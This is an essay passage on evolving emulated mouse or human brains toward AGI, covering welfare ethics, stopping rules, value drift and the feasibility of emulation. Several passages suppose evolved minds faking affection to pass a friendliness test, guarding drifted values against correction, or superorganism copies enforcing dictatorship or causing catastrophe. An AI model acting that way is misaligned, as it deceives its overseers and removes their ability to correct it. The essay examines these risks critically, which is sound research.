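If the human search also used a million variants, each raised for 20 years, the mouse search would clearly do less harm. But a search that starts at human level might need far fewer variants. Suppose a team could make a useful improvement to a human emulation with 1,000 variants, each tested for a year, and that damaged mice and damaged people are in distress for the same share of their time. The million-mouse search would then do less harm only if a year of a mouse's distress counts for less than a thousandth of a year of a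 person's. Many people would accept a ratio like that for death, but fewer would accept it for pain. A person can suffer in ways a mouse can't, such as by dreading the future, but it isn't obvious that this makes a person's distress a thousand times worse.

The team might try to make up for the harm by giving its mice pleasant lives. Bradley and Saad doubt that this works for Emma, and compare it to stealing from one person and giving a generous gift to a stranger. The objection applies especially to an evolutionary search, because pleasures given to the successful variants don't help the failed ones. The team would also have to make life worth living for the failed variants, which is harder than doing so for the successful ones.

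Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, would rule out both searches. In 2003 he compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. He hoped no ethics committee in a democracy would approve creating such infants, but said the machines could have and experience similar deficits, with no one to represent their interests. The comparison fits an evolutionary search better than it fits most AI research, because researchers running such a search know in advance that many of the minds it produces will be impaired.

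In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, that this increase could be enormous and irreversible, and that nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. He describes biological evolution as the first "explosion" of suffering on Earth and wants to prevent a second in machines. Using evolutionary search on emulated brains would come close to repeating the first explosion in software.

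Metzinger's proposed ban would cover emulated mice as well as emulated people, since he thinks that a being of low intelligence might still suffer intensely. It would also still be in force on the dates by which Schons optimistically expects both to exist. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. That objection seems weaker for a close copy of a brain that is known to suffer than for AI in general.

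Metzinger also looks for ways to make suffering impossible. He gives four conditions that any suffering being must meet, including that it is conscious and that it has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Removing any one of them would prevent suffering, which would solve most of the problem for an evolutionary search. But nobody knows how to remove a mouse's model of itself, or whether the mouse could still learn without one.

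### Consent and deletion

A human search seems better on consent, because a person might volunteer for an experiment and a mouse can't. If the software made only a small change to a volunteer's emulation, the copy would remember having agreed and might still agree. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes, for simplicity, that all emulations of one brain keep the original person's identity, which would make the copy the person who volunteered.

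The assumption gets harder to maintain as the changes accumulate. A variant from the hundredth round might share few of the volunteer's memories or wishes, and one grown from a mutated genome would share no memories. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that an emulation can't accept or refuse its own creation. Bradley and Saad add that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent at the next if the mind has changed drastically in between. Human volunteers can normally withdraw from medical research at any time, but a badly damaged variant might be unable to say it wanted to.

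Selection could also make emulations willing to accept how they are treated. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Mennen expected a similar selection effect among people who ran such searches on themselves, since anyone horrified by broken copies would not take part. If a search has favoured cooperative variants for hundreds of rounds, their agreement is poor evidence that the treatment is acceptable.

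A mouse's inability to consent is still an ethical problem. Young children can't consent either, and research on them is subject to stricter rules than research on adults. People usually defend animal experiments by saying that a mouse has no opinion about the research to override. But a mouse does want to avoid pain, so this defence is weaker for painful experiments than for painless ones.

The ethical difference between mice and people is greater when it comes to deleting emulations. Laboratory workers routinely kill mice at the end of a study, and many people who object to hurting animals accept killing them painlessly because they think a mouse has no plans for its future.

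Deleting an emulated animal might not amount to death if identical copies remain, a possibility BioEdge raises. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explores a related idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A living brain might depend on quantum details that are physically impossible to copy, while a digital emulation would not. Aaronson thinks the moral status of emulations could differ for this reason, and that people could work out a moral code for them without first deciding whether they are conscious. In an evolutionary search, however, each variant has its own mutations and experiences, so there is no duplicate unless somebody saves one.

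Saving the variants is feasible, since a million emulated mice at about a terabyte each would fill an exabyte, which a large data centre can hold. In the discussion under *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, the author agreed with a commenter that people should avoid killing copies and perhaps store them for later revival, since storage is probably less scarce than computing power. Bradley and Saad are more sceptical of backups. They ask how often anyone should make one and what would prevent somebody from deleting it later. They also think that backups reduce wrongful destruction only by adding to wrongful creation.

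Storage has one clear benefit. A stored variant feels nothing, so the team can put off a decision that deletion would make permanent. This matters most for a variant that might count as a person. There may never be a good reason to restart a mouse with incurable seizures.

### Replace, reduce, refine

In 1959, the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed that researchers replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods to cause less suffering. Many countries have since built these three aims into their rules on animal experiments.

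In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) describes an emulated animal as the ideal laboratory animal, but adds that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for an emulated one. If so, replacing living animals with software would not remove the ethical problem. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also said that developing accurate simulations will probably require experiments on living animals.

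A better form of replacement is to test something simpler than a whole animal. Before emulating whole mice, a team could simulate a few circuits from each variant and discard the variants that had seizures or fell silent.

The team could create fewer emulated mice by using evolution strategies, if these work on an emulated mouse as they do on language models. A run of 15,000 tests would create 98.5% fewer mice than a search of a million variants, but it might damage every mouse even if it makes progress.

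The obvious refinement is to make fewer changes to each variant, which does less harm but makes improvements harder to detect. The team would then need longer tests or more animals, so refinement here conflicts with reduction.

Laboratories that use living animals set humane endpoints, which are signs of suffering at which they must stop an experiment or kill the animal. Software could check an emulated mouse for these signs every second, far more often than staff can check living animals, and pause the emulation immediately. But suffering would be hard to recognise in a brain unlike any living one.

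### When the mice stop being mice

The animals-first argument depends on the subjects being animals, and a successful search would gradually turn them into something else. Suppose the million variants were spread evenly over the roughly ten doublings in neuron number between a mouse and a person. About 630,000 would have fewer neurons than a macaque, 210,000 would fall between a macaque and a chimpanzee, and 160,000 between a chimpanzee and a person.

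Neuron counts are only a rough guide to ability, and some doublings might take many more variants than others. But if most variants are worse than their parents, a successful search would still create around a hundred thousand damaged minds between ape and human. Starting from a mouse would avoid creating most of the damaged near-human minds that a million-person search would produce, though far from all.

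Suppose the best mice in some round can use tools, learn symbols and solve problems about as well as a chimpanzee. European Union law allows experiments on mice if the researchers can justify them, but forbids experiments on great apes in all but exceptional circumstances. These mice would have no ape ancestry, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status. If they are right, a mouse with an ape's mind deserves an ape's protection. Applying Sandberg's principle mechanically would then give the wrong answer, because the original system was a mouse. Researchers would have to compare each variant with the living animal whose mind it most resembles.

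Test scores alone won't show which animal an evolved mouse emulation most resembles in its inner life. A line of these mice could match apes on a set of puzzles, much as Tryon's rats mastered his maze, without acquiring anything like an ape's inner life. The capacity for pain may not rise with problem-solving ability at all, so protection from pain should apply in full from the first emulated mouse. Protection from deletion and confinement should grow as the variants show signs of planning for the future and understanding that they are individuals.

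A stopping rule would have to take this into account. The team should fix it in advance, because they will be most tempted to relax it when the search is going well. It should depend on the most advanced variant, since a few variants might already be persons even if the average one is not. It should also take effect early, because tests can miss abilities, and Shulman has argued that there may be little warning between mouse-level and human-level AI. Birch similarly thinks regulation should run ahead of the risks that current technology poses. If the aim is never to experiment on ape-like minds, the search should probably stop when any variant reaches the level of a monkey. The team would then make no new variants, and would either store the existing ones or keep them running in good conditions.

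Somebody outside the team would need to enforce the stopping rule. Chomanski stresses that emulations are vulnerable because anyone with access to the computer can erase or alter them. He imagines a genie who offers a man a child with a device in its body that lets him change its personality or kill it. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but plainly wrong in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that in the real world, the ethics of creating emulations depends mainly on what institutions stop people from abusing such power. He prefers competing institutions to a single central one, whereas Mennen wanted heavy regulation or a monopoly to prevent reckless searches. Mennen's approach seems better suited to a stopping rule, because if one laboratory ignored the rule and continued the search, its rivals could use that as an excuse to do the same.

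A search that stopped at the level of a monkey would still be more than three doublings short of a human brain. Beyond that point, the variants would be too much like apes for the usual defence of experiments on mice to apply, but for a long stretch they would still be unable to understand the project and agree to it. A search that starts from a mouse has to go through this stage, while one that starts from a human volunteer begins after it, with someone who can at least be asked.

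## What the evolved minds would value

An evolutionary search that starts from an emulation of a human volunteer would start with human values but might not keep them. *Value drift* is a change in what a mind wants as a side effect of changes made for another purpose. A search for intelligence could cause a lot of value drift, because many of the cells and chemicals that help a brain learn also make it fearful, affectionate or greedy.

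### How selecting one trait moves others

Biologists call it pleiotropy when a single genetic change affects several traits. Changing a single parameter of an emulation would often affect several traits too. Neurons that release dopamine, for example, help an animal learn from rewards and also affect how hard it will work for them. A mutation that strengthened their signal might produce a quicker learner that also cared more about rewards.

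Suppose that mutations that raise intelligence tend to lower compassion, with a correlation of −0.2. If the tester picks variants whose intelligence is 2 standard deviations above average, their compassion will be about 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations below average. Over 25 such rounds, the loss adds up to 10 standard deviations.

Compassion would also change by chance. If it moved about 1 unit up or down at random in each round, after 25 rounds it would typically be √25 = 5 units from where it started. Both figures assume that mutations don't change compassion on average. If most mutations damage it, as they probably damage most things a brain does, compassion will decline even if it has no link to intelligence, because a tester who scores only intelligence never rejects a variant for losing compassion.

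### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known experiment on such side effects began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that many domestic animals have floppy ears and patchy coats because people had bred their ancestors for tameness. He tested the idea on silver foxes. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, reports that the team started with 130 foxes, mostly from a fur farm. Every month until a pup was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food and tried to stroke it. The team bred only the tamest, typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The foxes had no training and little human contact, so that any change would come from their genes.

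The tamest foxes whimper for attention and lick people's hands. They made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70–80% by 1999. After 12 generations, the foxes' resting level of stress hormones was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by 30 generations it had halved again. Their brains contained more serotonin, which helps to inhibit aggression. Pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later instead of six, which gave them longer to bond with people. Tame kits could also follow human gestures such as pointing as well as dog puppies could, and better than unselected kits, though nobody had bred them for it.

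Some of the foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails. Belyaev thought this was because the genes that regulate behaviour through hormones also regulate the timing of growth, so breeders can't change one without disturbing the other.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) argue that the experiment shows much less than this. The foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had kept foxes since the late 1800s and deliberately selected for white markings. A photograph from 1922 shows a farmer holding a fox. White patches appeared in 12% of Belyaev's selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, but ears stayed floppy in only 0.23% and 0.17% of pups, respectively. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamest foxes within the selected line were the most likely to have these features,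 and chance alone can make a trait common in a small breeding population.

Skull measurements support the critics. Trut had reported that the tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts. In *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured 73 skulls and found that tame and unselected farm foxes barely differed in shape. Wild foxes differed from both groups nearly three times as much as the two differed from each other, and had about 7% more brain space relative to skull size. The unselected foxes were therefore a poor stand-in for the original animal. A team running a search on emulations could avoid this mistake by keeping the original scan and comparing every variant with it.

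Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, reply that Lord's criteria are too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that tameness is the only trait domestic animals clearly share. But this dispute is largely about physical traits rather than the motives involved in value drift. Lord and colleagues accept that the tame foxes inherit differences in social development. The changes least affected by the criticism are those closest to the behaviour under selection, such as changes in stress hormones and the onset of fear.

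The foxes' breeders selected for a motive, whereas the search would select for an ability. Tryon's rats and the large-brained guppies suggest that selecting for an ability can change other traits too, since the rats came to differ in motivation and the fish in personality. Work on red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, hints at a more worrying change. *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl* (Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen, 2017) describes breeding the birds for high or low fear of humans. After five generations, the fearful birds had heavier brains, even relative to their bodies. If the same genes cause both differences, breeding these birds for larger brains would tend to make them more afraid of people. This is only a possibility, because two small lines can also diverge by chance.

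By the fourteenth generation the two lines also played differently. Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025), in *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, found that chicks from the low-fear line ran about more and played more with objects, while chicks from the high-fear line sparred more. The team had predicted that the low-fear chicks would play more with objects, as domestic chickens do, but also that they would run less. Even with a domestic animal for comparison, they couldn't fully predict the side effects of selecting for tameness.

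*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, offers some reassurance because it concludes that domestication mostly changes how readily animals do things and leaves their basic drives intact. Junglefowl bred for low fear still want to perch and bathe in dust. However, this kind of breeding has limits that an evolutionary search might not share. The Siberian team also bred foxes for aggression for 35 years, but *On selection of foxes for enhanced aggressiveness and its correlated implications*, by Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues, reports that the animals became more aggressive only during the first 12 generations. A search that kept adding new mutations could change behaviour further, and the minds' values could also drift further.

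### Mennen's case for starting from a person

Alex Mennen accepted that careless selection would probably produce a dangerous mind, but thought an uploaded person offered a way out:

1. An upload starts with human values.
2. Selecting for intelligence in a brain that nobody understands will probably corrupt those values.
3. A sufficiently intelligent variant could work out how to improve itself with little further drift.
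4. The search might produce such a variant before its values had changed too much.

Mennen suggested two ways to improve the odds. One is to leave long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds have time to redesign the search and reduce the drift. The other is to stop once the variants are somewhat smarter than people and have them work on designing a safe AI from scratch. In the example above, stopping after five rounds instead of 25 would reduce the expected loss of compassion from 10 units to 2.

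A weakness of the third step is that a variant that has lost some of its compassion may not want it back, and might use its intelligence to protect its current values. The team could ask an unaltered copy of the volunteer to judge the variants. Mennen thought ordinary emulations would find the search easier to monitor because it would be slow in subjective time. But the judge would fall further behind the variants in intelligence with every successful round.

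Pausing and stopping early also require everyone to cooperate, since a rival who skipped the pauses would get ahead. Shulman warns that competition could force emulations to adopt alterations that make them more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. Mennen therefore favoured heavy regulation or a monopoly. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) tentatively recommends open research and free software instead, provided that people can secure the computers running emulations. That recommendation is for emulation in general, and for evolutionary search Mennen's view seems safer, because open software would let anyone with enough computing power run a hasty search.

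Mennen also worried about who would volunteer. Because early scans may well fail after destroying the brain, they will attract people who tolerate risk. The search also puts off anyone horrified by broken copies. Both effects would tend to exclude the cautious people who would take the most care over their values. Many people who are keen on uploading also worry about AI safety, which partly offsets this.

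One commenter on Mennen's post proposed scanning cryonically preserved brains, since their owners would not have to give up their lives to take part. That would weaken the first filter but not the second. Another commenter wanted to choose one suitable person and educate them in ethics, mathematics and brain biology, or upload a small group whose members could keep each other in check. Either plan requires someone to control who gets uploaded, which is another reason for regulation.

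### Slightly wrong or disastrously wrong

Mennen expected that a search starting from an upload could easily end somewhere between the best possible outcome and extinction, because it might only partly corrupt human values. A commenter found this much too hopeful and doubted that a slight change in goals would produce only a slightly worse outcome.

Mennen answered that it depends on the change. Suppose a mind initially cares equally about two goals, and spending x units of resources on either one satisfies it to the degree x/(x + 1). The table shows how fully the mind satisfies the second goal after different kinds of drift, if it always divides its resources as it prefers.

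| Weight on each goal | With 2 units of resources | With 998 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 (no drift) | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 80:20 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| 100:0 | 0 | 0 |

A powerful mind with two goals can nearly satisfy both, so a change in their relative weights hardly matters. Losing a goal altogether does more damage, and the damage grows as the mind becomes more powerful. Mennen thought a search might greatly increase a brain's abilities without changing how it encodes goals, so that mostly the goals' weights would change.

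The commenter replied that this was ludicrous for empathy and sadism, since no mind can satisfy both. Mennen pointed out that most pairs of goals aren't directly opposed. But one opposed pair may be enough to cause problems. If a mind's empathy only narrowly outweighs its cruelty, a small change in their relative strength reverses its behavior.

This is also why a partly corrupted human mind could be worse than an indifferent one. An AI that didn't care about people might kill everyone for their resources, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive in misery. The commenter feared a mind that still wanted people around and enjoyed cruelty or power, but had lost its compassion. Mennen agreed that outcomes worse than extinction were slightly more likely with uploads than with AI built from scratch, because human brains already have a capacity for malice. Some living people are intelligent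 and have very little compassion, so the combination is possible.

Another commenter took comfort that even if an upload killed everyone else, one human mind would survive and would probably create simulated people for company. However, if the upload were cruel, it would mistreat those people.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Economic competition, as well as the test for intelligence, would put pressure on the copies' values. Shulman argued in 2010 that it would spread self-sacrifice among related emulations. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. Cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and emulations that refused deletion would no longer earn enough to keep running. Most of the population would then belong to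 self-sacrificing groups, which Shulman calls *superorganisms*.

An evolutionary search depends on the same willingness, because most of the altered copies are deleted. Shulman expects groups that accepted deletion to improve faster than groups that resisted it, so self-sacrifice could spread even if no tester scored it.

Shulman gives an example of how self-sacrifice, which sounds like a virtue, could be dangerous. In the example, two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would regard those losses as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might regard them as routine because it could replace its dead with copies.

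Superorganisms could also prevent value drift caused by experience. A group could test a copy's loyalties exhaustively, save it, and keep replacing working copies with the saved one before experience changed them. A police force of such copies could enforce a ban on reckless searches, or a permanent dictatorship, depending on what the saved copy valued. Shulman therefore recommends shaping the character of the earliest emulations through careful selection and testing. But resetting copies would not prevent value drift caused by an evolutionary search, because the search has to keep the mutations that make its variants more intelligent, including any that also change their values.

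In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson questions whether many minds could share values so easily. He suspects Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file copied into any number of minds. Nobody has found such a file in a brain, but if there were one, a search could leave it alone and alter everything else, which would remove much of the problem.

### Starting from an animal

An emulated mouse has no human values for a search to preserve. It wants food, safety, mates and the company of other mice, and it has no language in which to learn a moral rule or explain what it wants, so Mennen's first step fails. His third step also fails for most of the search, because a mouse can't study the algorithm that is altering it. People would have to watch for changes in the minds' values themselves, over a much longer search and with no original whose values they wanted to keep.

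The obvious reply is that social mammals already form bonds, and people can raise them. Trut and others raised several of the tame foxes in homes or in the laboratory and found them as devoted as dogs. Some foxes that escaped from the farm came back days later. A team could likewise give its variants human companions from infancy, and teach them language and morality once they could learn.

However, what an animal learns from living with people depends partly on what it inherits. In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (2002), Hare, Brown and colleagues found that wolves raised by humans lacked dogs' skill at using human signals to find hidden food. Dog puppies only a few weeks old had the skill, even with little human contact.

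The foxes are evidence that selection can supply some of this inheritance, so the tester could select for friendliness as well as intelligence, though that would slow the search. If the tester chooses the most intelligent 1% of variants as parents, they will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. If the two traits are unrelated, choosing the most intelligent 10% and then the friendliest 10% of those leaves the same number of parents, but they will average only about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which reduces the gain in intelligence by about a third.

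Friendliness is also very different from morality. Trut describes tame pups snarling at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. A human-level mind with that temperament might love the people who raised it but not care about anyone else. A variant clever enough to understand the test might also fake affection to pass it.

Starting from a person may preserve much of human morality, but it means damaging people. A mouse would spare people, at least at first, but somebody would then have to build the morality. A macaque or chimpanzee wouldn't avoid this trade-off, because damaging an animal's mind is worse the more its social life resembles ours. A dog might be the best compromise on values alone, since breeders have spent thousands of years adapting dogs to life with people. But it lacks a primate's brain, and many people who accept experiments on mice would object to damaging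 a million dogs.

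## Whether the knowledge needed would make the emulation unnecessary

The choice of a starting brain matters only if somebody still wants to run the search once it becomes possible. By then, the knowledge needed to run it well may be enough to build an intelligent machine some other way. People who understand brains too little to choose good changes have to alter them blindly and use most of their computing on damaged variants. Once they understand enough to choose well, they may be able to program the useful parts directly and skip the emulation.

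The proposal therefore depends on a period in which people know enough to copy a brain and to guess which changes are worth testing, but not enough to design a mind. That period must last long enough for the search to finish.

### Copying without a theory

Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation requires knowing how a piece of cortex is organised, but not why it is organised that way.

Robin Hanson takes the same position. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people can create a brain emulation by understanding how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why this works at higher levels of organisation. He adds that understanding comes in degrees. Biologists only partly understand muscle, bone and skin, and engineers have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain.

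If Hanson is right, models of cell types would also give a search its list of things to vary, such as learning rates and ion-channel densities. There is already some guidance about which way to vary them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, mentions that changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects a person's cognitive style. A search could start with changes like that one without a theory of thought. But such changes only adjust a mind that already works, so they would do little to get from a mouse to a person. The memo cites the COMT example as a reason for concern, because if molecular details matter this much, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with an altered personality.

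### Cortese's fast upload

Franco Cortese expected an upload to fill the gap in knowledge by itself. His Lifeboat Foundation essay of 2013 argues that building an emulation first and then AGI could take less effort than building AGI alone:

1. An upload requires accurate models of the brain's small parts, but no theory of the mind.
2. Supercomputers in 2013 already had the processing power that the futurist Ray Kurzweil thought a human brain needed, 20 quadrillion calculations per second.
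3. A wealthy person could therefore become an upload long before most people could afford it.
4. Signals in a computer travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons, so the upload would think about a million times faster than a person.
5. If the upload existed even a week before anyone else built AGI, it would have many lifetimes in which to design one.

Cortese puts that week at 1,750 years of the upload's time, which can't be right, because he also puts a single day at 6,000 years. A million-fold speed-up would turn a week into about 19,000 years. The corrected figure strengthens his argument, provided the upload is that fast.

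An emulation almost certainly wouldn't be faster than a brain just because its signals travel faster. A computer must do an enormous number of calculations to simulate a single instant of brain activity. In a comment on the Lifeboat Foundation essay, p1esk objected that "signal speed does not equate to processing speed," especially when people are blindly copying something that evolved to work slowly. Another commenter, Lloyd Cloer, expected the first emulation to run only as fast as a person and to speed up as computers improved.

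*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows a rough check. It estimates that one human emulation would occupy about 20,000 chips of the H100 class, mainly because the data on its synapses has to fit in their memory. The emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the chips have to exchange results before the next step begins. At N times human speed, each step can take no longer than

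100/N microseconds

At five times human speed, that leaves 20 microseconds, of which the neuron calculations take about 11. At ten times, it leaves 10 microseconds, which is too little. At 100 times, it leaves one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back. Better chips could raise the limit of about five times, but Cortese's million times would leave only a tenth of a nanosecond. Light travels three centimetres in that time, so a machine that fills a building couldn't pass results from one end to the other.

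A week's head start is then worth five weeks of one person's work. Cortese also counted on the upload copying itself, but all the world's AI chips in January 2026 could have run only about 750 such emulations. At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, and an hour of its work costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a highly paid person's. The memo gives these figures as rough estimates, worked out with the help of an AI model, but they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for Cortese's conclusion to hold.

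They also imply that an evolutionary search among human emulations would be very slow. At five times human speed, 1,000 rounds of a simulated year each would take 200 years. The search through a million childhoods would occupy the world's chips for about 140 years if only arithmetic mattered, but for more than 5,000 years once memory is counted.

### Easier to build than to explain

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected designed machines to outpace simulated nervous systems, even if the simulations worked. Writing on Edge, an online forum for scientists, he cited the rule of "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis" from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems and designed artificial ones. The rule means that it is usually easier to build a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to work out how an existing one does so. Moravec thought that simulations would greatly speed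 up neuroscience, but that three things would limit their use: the cost of simulating fine detail, ethical objections as the simulations approached human scale, and people's poor understanding of how to modify them.

Moravec proposed keeping the evolutionary half of the proposal and dropping the emulation. He estimated that the largest nervous systems on Earth had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while machines were growing more complex ten million times as fast. In his approach, companies could build ever more capable robots and let the market select among them, using trial and error where they lacked insight.

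Steven Byrnes states Braitenberg's rule more sharply in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). Biologists have spent decades on the roughly thirty neurons that produce the rhythm in a lobster's stomach and still can't fully explain them, though a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes argues that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write software that does the same, even if they never understand how the neurons do it.

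Evolved systems are especially hard to copy from a diagram. Byrnes describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit of 37 logic gates on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked, but it relied on stray electrical effects between components and ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Someone who copied only the layout of the gates would have missed part of what made it work.

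In his 2023 essay on uploading, Byrnes also doubts that Hanson's approach of modelling the brain's parts would save much labour, because a brain may have about as many types of part as types of circuit. He thinks the number of circuit types can't exceed the low thousands, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.

Byrnes expects people to understand the cortex first, because he thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout, while the brainstem and hypothalamus, which supply instincts and drives, are a tangle of special cases. If he is right, people will know how a brain learns before they can copy a whole one, and somebody will use that knowledge to build an AI. Byrnes calls this forecast a gut feeling without much justification and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take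 centuries.

Byrnes still leaves a little room for the proposal. He expects that once people had an upload they understood, some would give it ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. A search could test many guided changes like these. But he thinks people would have uploads but no other brain-like AI for a couple of years at most.

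### Learning from a partial copy

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thinks people wouldn't have to understand the cortex either. *WBE and DRL* (2018) calls emulation, in some ways, the least efficient route to AGI and describes a middle way. Researchers would record many people's brain activity during tasks such as looking at pictures, then train an artificial network to produce similar activity as well as the right answers. The network would learn what the brains had in common rather than copy any one person, and Branwen hopes this would include the ability to learn from few examples.

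In 2020 Branwen argued to Alex Mennen that a project that starts by scanning insect-sized pieces of tissue and ends decades later with a human brain would produce expensive data throughout. People would train networks on that data in the meantime, and those networks might become AGI years or decades before the first person was emulated.

Mennen replied that evolution had fitted the brain's layout to the particular behaviour of its neurons, so the layout might be of little use to a network with different units. He suggested improving scanners but not models of neurons, since of the two only the models seemed likely to help other kinds of AI. However, he conceded that imitating the brain's activity instead of its layout might avoid his objection.

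Branwen admitted in 2018 that simpler methods with more data usually did better. Byrnes made the same point about a similar plan, noting that engineers have far more video than brain recordings to train on. Both were right, and brain data turned out to be unnecessary. This strengthens Branwen's case against emulation, because the rival networks didn't have to wait for scans.

### The case that the research is harmful

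If unfinished emulations are useful for building other AI, pursuing emulation could make the world more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues this at length. Benson-Tilsen thinks a complete human emulation would be very good to have, because it would start with human values and might be able to prevent a disaster from other AI. The trouble lies in the stages before it:

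1. Some features of a brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will go through a long period of partial success.
2. Any partial emulation that brings a project close to its goal will contain some of what makes brains powerful.
3. AI developers can take that part and use machine learning to fill in the rest.
4. Training makes a system more capable far more easily than it makes a system more human.
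5. A project this large is unlikely to keep its results secret.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects would end up in that range. An evolutionary search that starts from an animal is close to what Benson-Tilsen warns about. One example in the essay is somebody who takes another group's mouse emulation, multiplies its cortex and trains the result.

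Benson-Tilsen admits that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and to not being a neuroscientist. Benson-Tilsen thinks the contribution has been small because neuroscience hasn't got very far yet. Some companies hope to change that. One of them, Flourish, reportedly has $500 million and is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

Byrnes agreed that a project aimed at true human emulations would probably do harm, but he defended mapping the brain's wiring. Thousands of papers already describe the cortex, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how an animal learns, so he expects such maps to add little to AI. They could help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks compassion and other social drives originate. He estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate,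 describing them all would take centuries. Benson-Tilsen answered that this work may be safe only because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, which may also prevent it from making AI safe.

Another commenter thought the danger irrelevant because AI companies are making progress easily without emulating brains. The commenter would start by emulating flies, mice and small primates. They expected that even a chimpanzee emulation that somehow became superintelligent would treat people better than the successors of today's AI would. Benson-Tilsen replied that whatever a careful team did with its chimpanzee emulation, a less careful team could train a copy of it for other ends.

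Benson-Tilsen also answered the point about the companies. People who want an emulation to outthink other AI must believe that brains have some ability the companies' systems lack. If brains do have it, a partial emulation may reveal it, and if they don't, the emulation has no advantage. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer. A supporter who plans to copy a person could still want the emulation for its human values rather than its intelligence, but that reply isn't available to someone who plans to evolve a mouse.

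### What came first

AI companies have so far made progress without emulating brains. They train large neural networks to predict text and then improve them by reinforcement learning. These systems now write software, help with AI research and do advanced mathematics. No one has yet built an emulation that learns, even of a worm.

Emulation was therefore not the quickest route, with or without an evolutionary search. This counts against Cortese's position and against the proposal, mentioned in the philosophy paper *Everything and More*, that emulation is the most promising way to create human-level AI. Byrnes was right that other AI would advance faster than emulation, but he expected that AI to come from understanding the cortex, and in 2023 he doubted that language models would scale to AGI.

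The success of trained networks also weakens the original dilemma's premise that people have to understand a mind before they can build one directly. One of Benson-Tilsen's critics pointed out that engineers can read every activation inside today's AI systems and still have no theory of how they work. Emulation was once attractive because nobody would need to know how intelligence works. Training has the same advantage, and it doesn't require scanning a brain.

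The search might still work, even if a faster method reached general intelligence first. Random changes could improve an emulated mouse, and the hard step between apes and people might turn out to be small.

AI may now come first and help people build emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Learning the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain two to four more. The total is 7 to 20 months if little goes wrong. Max Schons is more cautious about how much AI can speed up the work, since it consists of dozens of steps that depend on one another, many of which involve handling tissue. On either view, a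 team that already had an AGI would no longer need an evolutionary search to produce one.

### If other AI development stopped

The route could still matter if governments halted other AI development for long enough. How long the halt would need to last depends on what AI it still allowed. Without help from AI much stronger than today's, the first human emulation is unlikely before the late 2040s, even on Schons's optimistic estimate, and the evolutionary search would come after that. If people already had AGI and agreed only to stop improving it, they might have an emulation in a year or two.

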